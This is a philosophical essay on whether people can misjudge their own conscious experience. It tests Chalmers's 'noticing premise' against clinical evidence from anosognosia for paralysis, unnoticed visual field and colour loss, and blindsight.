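A patient who knows about the paralysis gets a mismatch at every attempt to move. On this account, a patient with anosognosia still forms the intention and the prediction, but the comparison fails, either because the stroke has damaged it or because no signals come back. Nothing corrects the prediction, so the patient feels that the arm went up.

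In one test of the first two steps, people draw lines with one hand while they draw circles with the other, and the circling makes the lines oval. *Dissociations and similarities in motor intention and motor awareness* (Garbarini, Piedimonte and colleagues, 2013) describes the same effect in patients with anosognosia, although the hand that should be drawing circles is paralysed. Their brains must therefore be programming the circles.

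Berti, Bottini and colleagues (2005), in *Shared cortical anatomy for motor awareness and motor control*, mapped the brain damage of people with right-sided strokes who obstinately claimed that they could move. Denial was associated with damage to areas that plan and control movement, chiefly Brodmann's premotor areas 6 and 44 and motor area 4, and to the somatosensory cortex, which processes bodily sensation. The result suggests that the network that produces movements also monitors them. One difficulty is that damage to planning areas might also prevent someone from forming the intention to move. Berti's answer, reported in Sandra Blakeslee's *Discovering That Denial of Paralysis Is Not Just a Problem of the Mind* (2005), is that the supplementary motor area, a neighbouring region, was less affected or undamaged in these patients. That area may still generate the intentions.

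Vocat and colleagues found a somewhat different pattern, in which damage to the insula and nearby tissue was linked mainly to denial in the first three days, while damage to the premotor cortex and several other regions was linked to denial that lasted beyond a week. Studies that test patients at different times may therefore disagree about which regions are involved without any of them being wrong.

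Kenneth Heilman proposed an older theory, in which patients form no intention to move the arm. They therefore make no prediction that its stillness could contradict, and do not notice that they have failed to move it. In 1994 Gold and colleagues described a patient whose chest muscles, which both hemispheres control, did not tense when he tried to move his left arm. But Hildebrandt and Zieger found normal muscle activity in another patient when he imagined using both hands. Antoniello and Gottesman saw ten of their 29 patients lean forward with visible effort as they tried to reach. The others may have been trying too, since the examiners relied on what they could see. Some patients probably intend to move and others do not.

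The two theories imply different experiences. If Heilman is right about a patient, that patient doesn't feel the arm fail to move, but need not feel it move either. If the prediction account is right, the patient may vividly feel the arm going up.

Even in the second case, the theory doesn't settle whether patients feel themselves move, because a prediction might produce a belief without any feeling. Berti, Garbarini and Pia (2015), in *Action Generation, Intention, and Agency in Motor and Body Awareness Deficits*, describe false beliefs of movement, whereas *Bimanual coupling paradigm as an effective tool to investigate productive behaviors* (2013) describes a "false experience of having moved". The oval lines fit both descriptions, because they are good evidence of a motor programme, but a programme can run without the patient feeling it.

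### Whether the arm feels still

Ned Block uses these patients in *The Border Between Seeing and Thinking* (2023) to help argue that people can misjudge their own experience, and that Joe could too. He suggests that a patient who tries and fails to raise an arm may experience it as still while claiming that it moves. If so, the patient is in something like Joe's position. Block cites Fotopoulou and colleagues for the view that hallucinated movement probably does not explain the denial, and he adds that patients say they are moving their arms when they can clearly see that they are not.

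That last point holds only for some patients. Nearly half of those in Antoniello and Gottesman's study had lost part of their visual field, and many stroke patients with anosognosia also have neglect, a tendency to ignore everything on one side. A patient with neglect may not look at the arm. But neglect is not the whole explanation. Vocat and colleagues note that most patients with both conditions still deny the weakness when a doctor holds the arm up on their good side.

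Patients also cannot always feel that the arm is still. Tests found a loss of bodily sensation in 93 per cent of Antoniello and Gottesman's patients. In the Swiss study, loss of proprioception, the sense of where one's limbs are, was the strongest factor in anosognosia in the first few days. But Marcel and colleagues found some anosognosic patients with normal proprioception. Those patients best fit Block's description, if they were also looking at the arm.

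The rival reading is that the patient really feels the arm move and is wrong only about the arm, much as H.S. may really have had visual images and been wrong only in thinking that they showed her a pair of scissors. Bayne quotes a patient who had recently recovered from anosognosia and who said, when asked to raise the arm, "It feels like it's rising, but it's not." This is the best kind of evidence available, since the patient no longer had a false belief about the arm to defend. The reading may not fit every patient. Bayne points out that C.C. noticed no sound when she "clapped", so if she was having illusory feelings of clapping, they did not extend to hearing. He thinks the missing sound would have alarmed someone whose thinking was otherwise normal.

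A third possibility is that the patient feels nothing either way and says "yes" because trying to move normally results in movement. In *Illusory limb movements in anosognosia for hemiplegia*, Feinberg, Roane and Ali (2000) found that five of eleven patients with weakness of the left arm claimed movements that had not happened, and classed these claims as confabulation.

Antoniello and Gottesman tried to settle the matter by having the examiner ask patients "Did you do it?" after they had tried to grab the examiner's hand. Thirteen of the 29 said no but still denied that the arm was weak. They were right about what had just happened and mistaken about an ability, which people don't learn about through introspection.

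Nine patients said yes, and the examiners then asked most of them whether they had felt and seen the movement. Two took the claim back. One man said he had both felt and seen it, and a woman described how it felt and said she had some control over it. Another woman said she had felt her arm move, but could not say whether that was today or yesterday. A fourth patient thought she had moved her arm but was not certain, and did not think she had seen it move. The remaining three gave no useful answer or were not asked.

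When the examiners asked 24 patients to raise both arms, twelve claimed to have moved the left one. The examiners tested ten of those twelve again on another day, and six changed their answer.

Antoniello and Gottesman conclude that illusory feelings of movement are not the basis of the disorder. If they were, more patients should claim to move, and their claims should be more consistent and stop once they accept the paralysis. But four of the fifteen patients who accepted their paralysis within a week continued to claim movements.

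This is a good argument that felt movement does not cause denial in general, but a weaker one that patients do not feel movement. Someone who admits to being paralysed and still reports movement may be in the same state as Bayne's recovered patient, whose arm felt as if it was rising after she knew it was not. Feelings produced by a damaged brain could also come and go from one day to the next.

### What patients are asked

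The standard interview could not distinguish between these readings. The examiner starts with a general question, such as why the patient is in hospital, then asks whether the arm is weak and whether the patient can move it. Next, the examiner asks for a movement and then asks, "Did you do it?" The usual four-point scale, due to Edoardo Bisiach, records how far the examiner has to go before the patient admits the problem. Because the questions are about the arm, a patient who felt nothing and a patient with a strong illusion of movement could give the same answers and get the same score.

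Block himself notes that in the many videos he has watched of these patients, nobody asked a patient who was trying to move, "Are you having the experience as of moving your arm?" Even Antoniello and Gottesman's question "Did you feel it?" is ambiguous. It can mean "Did you feel the movement that you say you made?", and a patient convinced of having moved would naturally say yes.

Block's question would be an improvement, since a patient who answered it would have made a judgment about experience. But a "yes" would not show whether that judgment was true. If Block is right, the patient would say yes and be wrong, but a patient who felt an illusory movement would also say yes. A "no" would be more informative, because a patient who said "No, it feels still, but it is moving" would be judging the experience correctly and be mistaken only about the arm.

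A non-verbal test might help a little in finding out what patients feel when they try to move a paralysed arm. In *Proprioception as a sensory root for body and motor awareness* (2025), patients close their eyes while an examiner puts the affected arm in one of six positions, then copy the position with the other arm. Doctors could ask patients to use the other arm to copy whatever the paralysed arm seems to be doing as they try to lift it. But a patient who only believed that the arm was rising, without feeling it rise, would probably raise the other one too.

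### How far the patients resemble Joe

The patients' abilities are not intact, since the arm does not work. Their reasoning is harder to judge. Vocat and colleagues found that anosognosia was associated with disorientation, especially after the first week, but not with scores on tests of frontal lobe function. Marcel and colleagues found no strong link with general confusion. Another of Ramachandran's patients remembered the red hair band that he had put on her wrist but not that she had admitted, minutes later, to being paralysed. However, patients discount what they see, and Block concedes that they count as irrational in one respect, because they fall over when they try to walk on a leg that they do not know is paralysed. Chalmers could fairly say that this is more than an isolated false belief.

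Many patients sincerely believe that they can move the arm, and some that they have just moved it. The noticing premise is about the belief that they feel it move, and it is mostly unknown whether patients hold that belief. The answers Antoniello and Gottesman collected suggest that a few do, most of them hesitantly.

A patient who has lost all sensation in the arm may have no feeling of movement or stillness to be wrong about. Where some sensation remains, Block's reading and the illusion are both possible, and the recovered patient's remark favours the illusion in at least one case. Even if Block is right about other cases, those patients are mistaken about one limb or one side of the body and may judge the rest of their experience correctly, whereas Joe is wrong about nearly everything he sees, hears and feels.

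## Half-blindness, lost colour and slow loss of sight

Monroe Cole, a professor of neurology in Cleveland, had heart surgery in January 1997, when he was 63. He examined himself in the recovery room and found that he had lost the right half of his visual field. A scan showed a stroke in his left occipital lobe and no other damage. This kind of vision loss, called hemianopia, affects what both eyes see, but people often feel as though the trouble is in one eye, according to *Homonymous Hemianopsia*, a patient guide from the North American Neuro-Ophthalmology Society.

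Cole went on with his career. In *When the left brain is not right*, he writes that he is generally unaware of the blind half of his visual field unless he attends to it or bumps into something on his right. His colleagues, patients and friends don't notice it unless he tells them. He sometimes starts writing on a line that already has words further to the right, because he sees only the blank left part.

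One reason people can overlook hemianopia is that they do not normally keep their eyes still. Doctors map the visual field while the patient stares at a fixed point, and Cole remarks that the map is in some respects an artefact of this method. In everyday life, when he searches for something on his right, his eyes jump past it, which brings it into the half he can see. He notices the hemianopia only if he makes an effort to hold his gaze on one spot.

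Blind areas, or scotomas, do not look black. Peli, Goldstein and Jung (2023), in *The Invisibility of Scotomas I*, point out that most simulations wrongly show them as dark patches, although patients usually see neither a patch nor the things it would hide. Their own simulation leaves out whatever was in the blind area and closes the picture up around it. In a natural scene the join is barely visible, and moving the eyes does not reveal it.

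So Cole has to keep finding out about his blind half by checking, and as a neurologist he knows how. Most people on a stroke ward do not know how to check, and many do not know there is anything to check for.

### How many people do not know

Among patients with hemianopia, doctors often count as unaware those who fail to notice or report it even when asked. Michel and colleagues collected figures from earlier studies, which put the proportion of unaware patients at 19, 41, 55, 62, 85 and 88 per cent.

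They suggest that some of this spread comes from when the patients were tested. The study with the lowest figure tested patients within a week of the stroke, while the one that found 62 per cent tested them within 24 hours. A patient who has been walking about for several days has had more chances to bump into things and wonder why.

Timing probably doesn't explain all of the difference, because unawareness can still be common much later. Azouvi and Peskine, in *Anosognosia and denial after right hemisphere stroke*, report that among French patients already in rehabilitation units, 46 per cent of those with right-hemisphere damage were unaware of their visual impairment, compared with 10 per cent of those with left-hemisphere damage. The mix of patients in a study can therefore change its result a great deal.

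Estimates of how many patients are unaware of their loss also depend on what researchers count. *Adaptation to poststroke visual field loss*, a systematic review, cites a study of 479 people who had lost part of their visual field, in which only 16 per cent did not complain of the loss. *A Prospective Profile of Visual Field Loss following Stroke*, which reports that British research, concludes that most patients were aware of their loss and that about 10 per cent had no symptoms. But complaints are a rough guide to awareness. Some patients may have known of their loss and not mentioned it, and others may have complained only because a doctor had already told them about it.

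These studies do not give a single rate, but even by the lowest estimate, about one patient in six has lost a large part of the visual field and does not mention it.

### Patients who reason well

Chalmers defends the noticing premise by arguing that people who deny their blindness are no longer fully rational. Hemianopia is a good test of that defence, because a small stroke at the back of the brain can cause it without affecting much else.

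In *Hemianopic anosognosia* (1997), Celesia, Brigell and Vaphiades examined 32 consecutive patients who had lost half or a quarter of the visual field, and found that 20 were unaware of the loss. Of these 20, 17 had neglect and nine were also unaware of a bodily deficit. But eight of the 32 had hemianopia with no cognitive, motor or bodily sensory trouble, and three of them did not know they had it. Four others did know, although their brain damage was much like that of the three.

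*Undoubtedly unaware of homonymous hemianopia* (Klingbeil, Mühlig and colleagues, 2024) reports on 29 patients with hemianopia after a first stroke, 12 of whom were unaware of it. Those 12 did not differ significantly from the others in general cognition, mental flexibility or memory. A study this small could easily miss a modest difference, but it found no sign of a general breakdown in their thinking.

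The patients' reaction to testing is perhaps better evidence of their good sense. According to Michel and colleagues, they often accept that they have a deficit once a clinician demonstrates it by mapping their visual field. A woman who misses every light on her left and concludes that she cannot see on that side is responding normally to evidence. H.S., the blind woman who described an exercise book, never drew such a conclusion during her interviews.

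Unawareness of hemianopia sometimes lasts for months despite demonstrations. *The “Altitudinal Anton’s Syndrome”* (Carota, Bianchini and colleagues, 2013) describes a 69-year-old who lost the upper half of the visual field after a stroke and argued that nothing was wrong. Cole adds that even intelligent patients are often surprised when a doctor demonstrates a hemianopia that other doctors have demonstrated many times before. They seem to accept the result each time and then forget it, perhaps because nothing they see in the next few hours reminds them.

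### A man who saw only grey

Other strokes remove colour vision but leave the perception of shape and movement largely intact. This condition, cerebral achromatopsia, results from damage on both sides of the brain where the occipital and temporal lobes meet. In *Anosognosia for cerebral achromatopsia*, von Arx, Müri and colleagues (2010) studied a man who had lost his colour vision and did not know it. They recorded his eye movements during everyday tasks and showed that his ability to use colour was severely impaired.

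When they showed him objects of various colours, he maintained that all of them were greyish. He was astonished and blamed poor lighting. Michel and colleagues report that when someone asked whether it had been difficult to eat colourless food, he answered, "No, not at all! You just know what color your food is." He said that spinach, for example, is just green.

His answer suggests how he could have missed the loss. He still knew what colour things were, so he never had to look at the spinach to find out. People rarely need colour to tell what is on a plate, and if the spinach looked odd, he could blame the light. Cole once made a similar mistake. From a distance, a garden chair he had painted white looked grey to him, and he wondered why the decorators had repainted it. When he walked over, he saw that it was still white.

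Similar reports go back to 1888, when Louis Verrey described a patient who could not see colours in the right half of the visual field and was unaware of this. In 1994 Paulson and colleagues reported two more patients with partial loss of colour, who described objects as "washed out" but did not recognise that their colour vision had changed.

Von Arx and colleagues tested their patient repeatedly over two months. He was untroubled when he saw everything in grey, and began to notice the problem when he could see some colour. As his colour vision steadily improved, he became more aware that it was poor. Colours stopped seeming strange to him only when his colour vision was almost normal.

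### How people discover a loss

In 1990 the neurologist D. N. Levine offered a possible explanation for why, surprisingly, a smaller loss of sight can be easier to notice than a larger one. As Michel and colleagues summarise his view, a loss of sight is not immediately obvious to the person who has suffered it and has to be inferred. The clues might be a bruised shoulder, a skipped word, or a doctor's finger that seems to come from nowhere. Celesia and colleagues similarly attribute most unawareness of hemianopia to "failure of discovery".

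Michel and colleagues turn this idea into a framework with three steps.

1. Damage to the visual system weakens or cuts off the signals from some part of the scene.
2. The brain compares the signals it receives with those it would expect from normal sight. If they do not match, an error signal results.
3. Metacognitive processes weigh the error signal against what the person already believes about their own sight, and the person concludes that something is wrong.

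If no error signal arises, or if one arises but does not affect the person's beliefs, they still think their sight is fine. Michel and colleagues sum this up in the slogan "no news is good news".

The framework extends an older theory, the cognitive awareness model, which psychologists developed to explain why people with Alzheimer's disease are often unaware of how bad their memory is. In that model, a comparison mechanism checks a person's performance on a task against a "personal database" of how they usually perform. When it detects a failure, it updates the database and signals a separate system that produces awareness. Any of these parts can fail. If the database doesn't update, for example, a woman might realise that she has missed an appointment but still think her memory is excellent. According to *The neurological implications of metacognition*, emotion may also interfere with the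 comparison when the truth would be intolerable.

Robin Morris and Daniel Mograbi later added separate comparison mechanisms for particular abilities, which allows for patients who are unaware of a visual loss but well aware of other problems. Michel and colleagues object that the model does not explain why the comparison for vision would fail and cannot account for hallucinations. They propose that the process can fail through filling-in, lost expectations or poor metacognition.

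#### Filling-in

The brain may supply the missing signals itself. Everyone has a blind spot in each eye, where the optic nerve leaves the retina, but nobody notices it in ordinary life because the brain fills it in. H.S. may have done something similar on a much larger scale, with mental images. Her brain would then have found little difference between what it received and what it expected. She would also have had to mistake the images for sight to be deceived.

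Cole had many hallucinations in the blind half of his visual field, but they did not hide his blindness from him because he could tell them from real things. For weeks he saw horses, dogs and people there, dancing and swirling, and often a pony that he recognised as his granddaughter's, though it was the wrong colour. On the drive home from hospital, he kept seeing tall, cream-coloured buildings to the right of the road. On bends he wondered whether one was blocking the way, but he grew more certain that the road was clear as the car went on.

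Celesia and colleagues found that patients who saw flashes or hallucinations were usually aware that they had lost part of their sight. If filling-in were the usual cause of unawareness, one would expect these patients to be unaware. People with hemianopia sometimes see a shape as complete when part of it lies in the blind half of the visual field, but Michel and colleagues know of no evidence that the brain can fill in an entire half.

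#### Lost expectations

Someone who is asked whether anything is wrong with their sight may try to remember or picture how things used to look, which probably uses some of the same brain areas as seeing. If the stroke had disabled areas that the colour patient needed for both seeing and picturing colour, his idea of normal sight would have been as grey as what he actually saw.

Partial recovery would then bring awareness, because the areas would work well enough for him to picture how a red thing should look but not well enough for him to see it that way. Von Arx and colleagues came to a similar conclusion, suggesting that the feeling of having lost colour may depend on the function that remains in the damaged colour centre. This account would also explain why some patients with Anton's syndrome first realise they are blind as their sight begins to return.

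The colour patient's recovery has other possible explanations. After two months of colour tests, he could have inferred that he was bad at them. As some colours came back, he may also have noticed that others beside them looked dull. And he must have kept some of his expectations about colour, because he was astonished to find that everything looked greyish. Once someone had made him look, knowing that spinach is green was enough for him to realise that something was wrong.

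The explanation is also difficult to apply to the seven hemianopia patients who had no other deficits. Four knew about their hemianopia and three did not, although their damage was similar. If the damage had abolished their expectations of normal sight, all seven should have been unaware.

#### Poor metacognition

In other patients the error signal may arise without changing what they believe. Michel and colleagues cite a 1991 report by McDaniel and McDaniel on a patient with Anton's syndrome who had injured optic nerves and bruising of both frontal lobes. Damage to the optic nerves stops signals from reaching the brain but should not stop someone picturing normal sight, so the patient's brain should have registered a mismatch. The bruising probably explains why the patient was unaware of the mismatch. Metacognition depends partly on the frontal lobes, and about three quarters of people with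 frontotemporal dementia, which shrinks these lobes, are unaware of their illness. Michel and colleagues concede that such cases of Anton's syndrome are very rare and hard to interpret.

Hemianopia may involve a much milder version of the same failure. Klingbeil and colleagues gave their patients riddles with five clues that gradually narrowed down a word. After each clue, the patients guessed the word and rated how sure they were. After the first two clues, when there was still little evidence, patients who were unaware of their hemianopia were more confident than patients who knew about theirs and healthy people of the same age. Someone who easily feels sure might also be quick to blame a collision on clumsiness.

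Michel and colleagues note that this overconfidence may have preceded the stroke or resulted from it. The difference matters to Chalmers. Many healthy people are overconfident, so if these patients always were, calling their cognition impaired would mean calling a good part of the population impaired. If the stroke made them overconfident, he can point to a genuine impairment, but it is mild and hardly amounts to irrationality.

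### Slow loss

A stroke changes someone's sight within minutes or hours, so they could notice the difference as it happens. Many eye diseases progress too gradually for that. In open-angle glaucoma, raised pressure inside the eye damages the optic nerve over ten or fifteen years. Vision blurs at the edges and is eventually lost there. Michel and colleagues quote a patient from a 1977 study who said, "If I had symptoms, I might be worried." Some patients in that study said their sight was better than before they developed the disease.

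The US Centers for Disease Control says that half of people with open-angle glaucoma do not know they have it. That figure includes all undiagnosed cases, so it does not show how many people are unaware of a large blind area. Many people with early glaucoma may have lost very little sight and may have nothing to notice yet.

Research on macular degeneration comes closer to measuring that. The disease damages the centre of the retina, which people use for reading and recognising faces. In 2012 Fletcher, Schuchard and Renninger studied 153 people with blind areas that remained when both eyes were open. Of these people, 56 per cent were unaware of their blind areas, even though the largest were 30 degrees across, which Michel and colleagues compare to the size of a hand held at arm's length. The patients' median age was 84, according to Retinal Physician's *Patient Awareness Of Binocular Central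 Scotomas In AMD*. Michel and colleagues also cite higher figures, of 84 and 98 per cent. But the 98 per cent comes from a survey of how many elderly Koreans knew about their cataracts or macular degeneration, and people may know that their sight is poor without knowing which disease is responsible.

Slow loss fits the framework well. What people expect from their sight probably depends on what it has been like recently, so if it gets a little worse each month, their expectations drop too. The comparison never finds a large difference, and no error signal arises. Michel and colleagues call this adapting to a "new normal", and compare it to the way healthy viewers miss large changes that happen gradually in a picture. People also change their behaviour. A man who has learned to turn his head before crossing the road, for example, has fewer near misses that could alert him to the loss.

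With practice, people can learn where their blind areas are. In *Training eye movements for visual search in individuals with macular degeneration*, one participant with a blind area at the top right reported noticing for the first time that the financial news shows share prices in the top right corner of the screen. Another noticed an exit sign in the same position. A third had thought his blind area was mostly at the top left, and realised after training that he was missing things across the upper part of the scene. This is close to Levine's idea of discovery by inference, since the participants learned about their blind areas by finding things in them.

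The sense of smell also fades slowly, often without people noticing. Claire Murphy and colleagues (2002), in *Prevalence of Olfactory Impairment in Older Adults*, tested how well 2,491 people aged 53 to 97 in Beaver Dam, Wisconsin, could identify common smells. Of these, 24.5 per cent scored low enough to count as impaired, but only 9.5 per cent reported an impaired sense of smell. Among impaired people aged 80 and over, fewer than one in five reported the impairment.

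Some of these people may have smelled the coffee normally but been unable to name it, in which case they were right to say that nothing was wrong with their noses. Others may have compared their sense of smell with that of friends the same age, who had lost as much of theirs. But the gap between the test results and the reports is too large to be explained by these possibilities alone, and many of these people had presumably grown used to smelling less and less.

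### What the patients are wrong about

Michel and colleagues conclude that experience can change drastically without the change being obvious to introspection. Their evidence supports this and shows that someone can miss a great loss without being irrational. But the noticing premise is about present experience and allows for overlooked changes.

The colour patient may have believed for days that his sight was normal. As far as anyone knows, he had formed this belief long before the stroke and never re-examined it. As soon as someone showed him coloured objects and he attended to how they looked, he correctly said that they looked greyish. He was then wrong about the lighting, but that was a mistake about the room, not about how things looked to him. Joe, by contrast, never gets the right answer, however long he looks.

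If a nurse had asked the man at lunch, before any of the tests, whether his spinach looked green, he might well have said "Of course", since he knew that spinach is green. For a moment he would have been wrong about how something looked to him. But he would have been answering from memory, and a second look would probably have corrected him.

It is also uncertain whether he had lost all experience of colour. *The achromatic 'philosophical zombie', a syndrome of cerebral achromatopsia with color anopsognosia* (Carota and Calabrese, 2013) describes another patient with lasting loss of colour vision after strokes on both sides of the brain, who still recognised colours more often than chance. This patient was also more confident when the answers were more accurate. Someone who reports seeing no colour may therefore retain some information about it, and perhaps a trace of the experience.

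For hemianopia it is harder to say what the mistake is. Suppose a patient who is blind on the left says there is no gap in what she sees. If blind areas do not look like anything, she is right, because her experience contains no gap. If she says instead that what she sees extends as far to the left as to the right, she is wrong while she keeps her eyes still. But most people look around as they answer a question about their sight, and within a few seconds she does see the whole room. A doctor who asks whether she has any trouble with her eyes will not find out which of these claims she believes.

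The test that maps her visual field does concern her present experience, because she has to keep her gaze on one point and report each light as she sees it. She reports none on the left. She has judged correctly, light by light, that she sees nothing there, and from this she infers that half of her sight is missing. The same is true of most patients who accept their hemianopia when a doctor shows it to them. They were unaware that their experience had changed, and perhaps had never considered how far it extended, but they were not wrong about it while attending to it.

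The 69-year-old who kept arguing is a better candidate for Joe's kind of mistake, because showing him the loss did not change his mind. But he also tended to miss things on his left when something else appeared on his right, a sign of disturbed attention. Carota and colleagues suggest that damage to the right hemisphere may be necessary for such denial. The patient may have reasoned well about other things, but a defender of the noticing premise could fairly doubt that his cognition was unimpaired.

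These patients are therefore not the counterexample that critics of Chalmers need, although they reason better than many people who deny blindness or paralysis. But the critics can still use Levine's point. If people generally learn that they have lost something by failing at things, it is no surprise that Joe, who never fails at anything, does not learn of his loss.

Chalmers can answer that the colour patient did not have to infer that the objects looked grey. He looked at them and said so, as we would expect of a rational person who attends to his experience if the noticing premise is true. But the patient had also lost most of his ability to use colour, so we can learn little from his report about Joe, who has kept that ability.

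## Blindsight: sight-guided responses without reported sight

Someone who had lost an experience but kept some of the abilities that normally go with it would test the noticing premise better than the man who saw only grey. People with blindsight may be like that. They have damage to the primary visual cortex and say they see nothing in the part of the visual field that the damaged area served. But when an experimenter shows them something there and insists on a guess, they are right far more often than chance.

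Blindsight is the opposite of Anton's syndrome. Patients with blindsight keep some use of their sight, but they say they no longer experience seeing and know they have lost something.

### D.B. and the guessing experiments

Blindsight research grew out of a puzzling difference between monkeys and people. Monkeys without a primary visual cortex can still learn to tell some visual displays apart, but people with similar damage say they are blind. Weiskrantz (1996) explains in *Blindsight revisited* that this gap narrowed when researchers tested patients with methods designed for animals, which can choose between options but cannot describe what they see.

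The first famous patient, D.B., had damage to his right primary visual cortex and reported seeing nothing on his left. In 1974 Lawrence Weiskrantz, Elizabeth Warrington and colleagues flashed lights on his blind side and asked him to move his eyes to where he guessed each light had been. According to *Visual perception from the perspective of a representational, non-reductionistic, level-dependent account*, his eye movements matched the positions only weakly. When he reached with a finger instead, the match was very clear, especially for larger targets. He also did well above chance at telling an X from an O and a horizontal line from a vertical one.

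Psychologists call this kind of test a forced choice, because the person has to pick an option even if they have no idea which is right. Patients often say that they are just guessing. But *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision* (Ian Phillips, 2021) quotes the 1974 report, in which D.B. describes a "feeling" that a figure was "smooth" (the O) or "jagged" (the X). When he had to choose between red and green, he said "green" if he had a stronger feeling that something was there.

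Later tests showed that D.B. could do less than this suggests. When Weiskrantz gave him pairs of figures whose lines had the same orientations, his performance fell to chance. He could not tell a triangle with straight sides from one with curved sides, or say whether two letters on his blind side were the same. He had probably told the X from the O by the tilt of their lines, without perceiving either shape. Metal clips in his brain have prevented anyone from mapping his lesion accurately. He also seems to have recovered some ordinary sight in later years.

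### G.Y.

Most of the later evidence comes from one man, G.Y. Because of a road accident when he was eight, he lost the primary visual cortex in his left hemisphere, except for a small part that serves the centre of gaze. He says he lost all vision to his right, and that as a boy he used to walk into lamp-posts.

In some conditions G.Y. can tell almost without error which way something is moving on his blind side. To find out whether he was aware of the movement, Weiskrantz and colleagues gave him four keys. He used two to report which way a spot had moved, guessing if necessary, and the other two to report whether he had had any experience at all, however slight. As the experimenters reduced the contrast between the spot and its background, he reported experience on far fewer trials but kept getting the direction right. Slow movement had a similar effect.

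Kentridge, Heywood and Weiskrantz (1997) found the same gap when they asked G.Y. in which of two short intervals a black disc had flashed. At two places on his blind side he was right on 98 and 97 per cent of trials, but he reported awareness on only 65 and 62 per cent. Even if all his mistakes came on trials without reported awareness, he was right on more than nine in ten of those trials.

Researchers distinguish two types of blindsight, which can occur in the same person. In type 1, the patient reports no awareness of any kind. In type 2, the patient has a feeling that something happened but denies seeing it. G.Y. has compared his awareness of movement to a black shadow moving on a black background, and to "a mouse under a blanket". Phillips notes that G.Y. also said his awareness of some faint displays deserved a score of "minus one or minus two". If G.Y. can rank trials on which he is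 supposedly unaware, he may have been faintly aware on some of them.

Early explanations of blindsight were more ordinary than unconscious vision. Light from the display might have scattered into the patient's good half-field, or he might have moved his eyes. To check for scattered light, experimenters aimed a stimulus at the natural blind spot. Patients did not detect it there but did detect it in the blind area around that spot, so stray light could not explain their responses. Small islands of working visual cortex might explain some cases, including one that Fendrich and colleagues reported, but tests that tracked G.Y.'s eyes found none.

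No one knows how many people have blindsight. Weiskrantz says that only a minority of patients with this kind of damage show evidence of it. For instance, the patients in *Pulvinar Lesions Disrupt Fear-Related Implicit Visual Processing in Hemianopic Patients* all performed at chance when they had to detect something in the blind half of their visual field or judge its shape. Phillips points out in *Making sense of blindsense* that few studies have looked at how common blindsight is. Large conclusions about consciousness thus depend on a handful of people, and on G.Y. in particular.

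### Two conclusions from the same patients

If G.Y. had no experience on the trials where he reported none, the brain can take in information about the world and use it in a deliberate choice while the person experiences nothing. This possibility made blindsight famous. It may also appeal to a critic of Chalmers, because it would show that a person can do something without the experience that normally accompanies it. But G.Y.'s brain does not work as it did before the accident, so his case can't help us decide whether experience could fade in someone whose brain kept working in the same way.

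The patients' own statements seem to favour Chalmers. D.B. and G.Y. still used visual information without thinking that they saw. G.Y. also answered, trial by trial, whether he was aware of a flash. He could have learned from the lamp-posts that he was blind on his right, as other people discover hemianopia, but not whether he was aware of a particular flash. If his answers were correct, his judgments closely followed his experience as it came and went, as a rational person's should according to the noticing premise.

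Blindsight patients say they don't see, but one reason not to make too much of this is that the definition of blindsight selects for it. If a patient lost visual experience, kept some visual ability and went on saying "I see it", doctors would conclude that some sight had survived and would not diagnose blindsight. Phillips mentions two patients, G.N. and F.B., who had completely lost the part of the primary visual cortex that served their blind areas, yet almost always said confidently that they saw things there. They could draw and describe their experiences. Most people would believe them, and probably should. But anyone who thinks visual experience is impossible without the primary visual cortex has to say that G.N. and F.B. are wrong about their own experience.

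The other reason is that G.Y.'s damage may have directly affected his reports. The information that lets him guess the direction of a spot evidently doesn't reach whatever produces a confident "I saw it", so he would deny seeing the spot whether or not he had some experience of it.

### Sensitivity and the response criterion

Researchers have long disputed whether G.Y. had any experience on the trials where he denied it. The dispute depends on signal detection theory, which separates two influences on a person's answers. Sensitivity (d′) measures how well the person's senses distinguish a stimulus from its absence, and the response criterion (c) measures how much evidence the person requires before saying yes.

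Suppose a man's visual system produces a reading on every trial, and the readings vary randomly with a standard deviation of 1. They average 0 when the screen is blank and 1 when there is a flash. The averages are one standard deviation apart, so d′ is 1. If he says "yes" whenever the reading is above 0.5, halfway between the averages, his criterion is neutral and c is 0. He will report about 69 per cent of the flashes and also report a flash on about 31 per cent of the blank trials.

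In 1998 Paul Azzopardi and Alan Cowey found that G.Y.'s criterion in a yes-or-no test was about 1.87. If the man in the example is equally cautious, he says "yes" only when the reading is above 2.37. He will then report fewer than 9 in 100 flashes, and will report a flash on about 1 in 100 blank trials, so an examiner would think him practically blind.

Then the examiner shows him two intervals, one of which contains a flash, and makes him choose which one it was. His caution makes no difference because he only has to pick the interval with the higher reading, and he will be right about 76 times in 100 with the same vision as before.

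Caution of this kind may have nothing to do with experience. In *Consciousness and Criterion*, Phillips (2016) imagines paying someone a dollar for each stimulus they correctly report and fining them 100 dollars for each one they report when nothing was there. The person would soon deny seeing stimuli they could detect quite well, but few people would conclude that the money had changed what they saw.

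### Phillips's case for degraded sight

Phillips argues that patients with blindsight have weak and strange conscious vision, and that they deny it because their criterion for reporting it is very cautious. Campion, Latto and Smith made a similar proposal in 1983, but most researchers came to think that later experiments had refuted it.

If the patients are being cautious, their answers should change when the question does. Petra Stoerig and Erhardt Barth (2001) showed G.Y. bright white spots all over his blind half-field. When told to press a button if he saw something, he hardly ever pressed it, except for spots near the centre of his gaze. When told to press if he was aware of something, he responded to the same spots over much of the blind area. Reports can also change when patients have more answers to choose from. A patient called S.L. first said whether she had seen each stimulus or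 guessed, then used a scale with four levels. Her "guessed" answers turned out to cover both "no experience" and "weak experience". When she reported no experience on the finer scale, she did no better than chance.

These results are less decisive than they look. Phillips himself wrote in 2016 that patients might overstate their awareness when asked a softer question, and that the evidence could not rule this out. Matthias Michel and Hakwan Lau (2021), in *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?*, add that S.L. performed at chance in four of the five tasks while reporting awareness more than half the time. The awareness she reported was often unrelated to the feature she was trying to judge.

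Phillips also thinks that patients with blindsight do not see objects, shapes or colours in the blind area, and that at most some part of it stands out from its surroundings. This fits an experiment in which G.Y. could tell a red patch from a green one almost perfectly, but his performance collapsed when the patch appeared while his eyes were shut. He had apparently been responding to the sudden change, which was more striking for one colour than the other. Someone with such limited experiences might well hesitate to call them seeing.

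G.Y. may have further reasons to hesitate to say he sees something. He has thought of himself as blind on that side since childhood. Laboratories around the world have flown him in because he responds to things he says he does not see, and he reads the research about himself. Phillips does not accuse him of lying but thinks such expectations could affect how a person describes a faint impression.

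### Michel and Lau's reply

Michel and Lau accept that G.Y. is sometimes aware of fast, high-contrast movement. They think the case for unconscious vision depends on faint, slow or stationary displays. They say a vague feeling of something happening cannot explain how he discriminates between specific features. Without unconscious vision, he would have to be conscious of the features themselves to do this.

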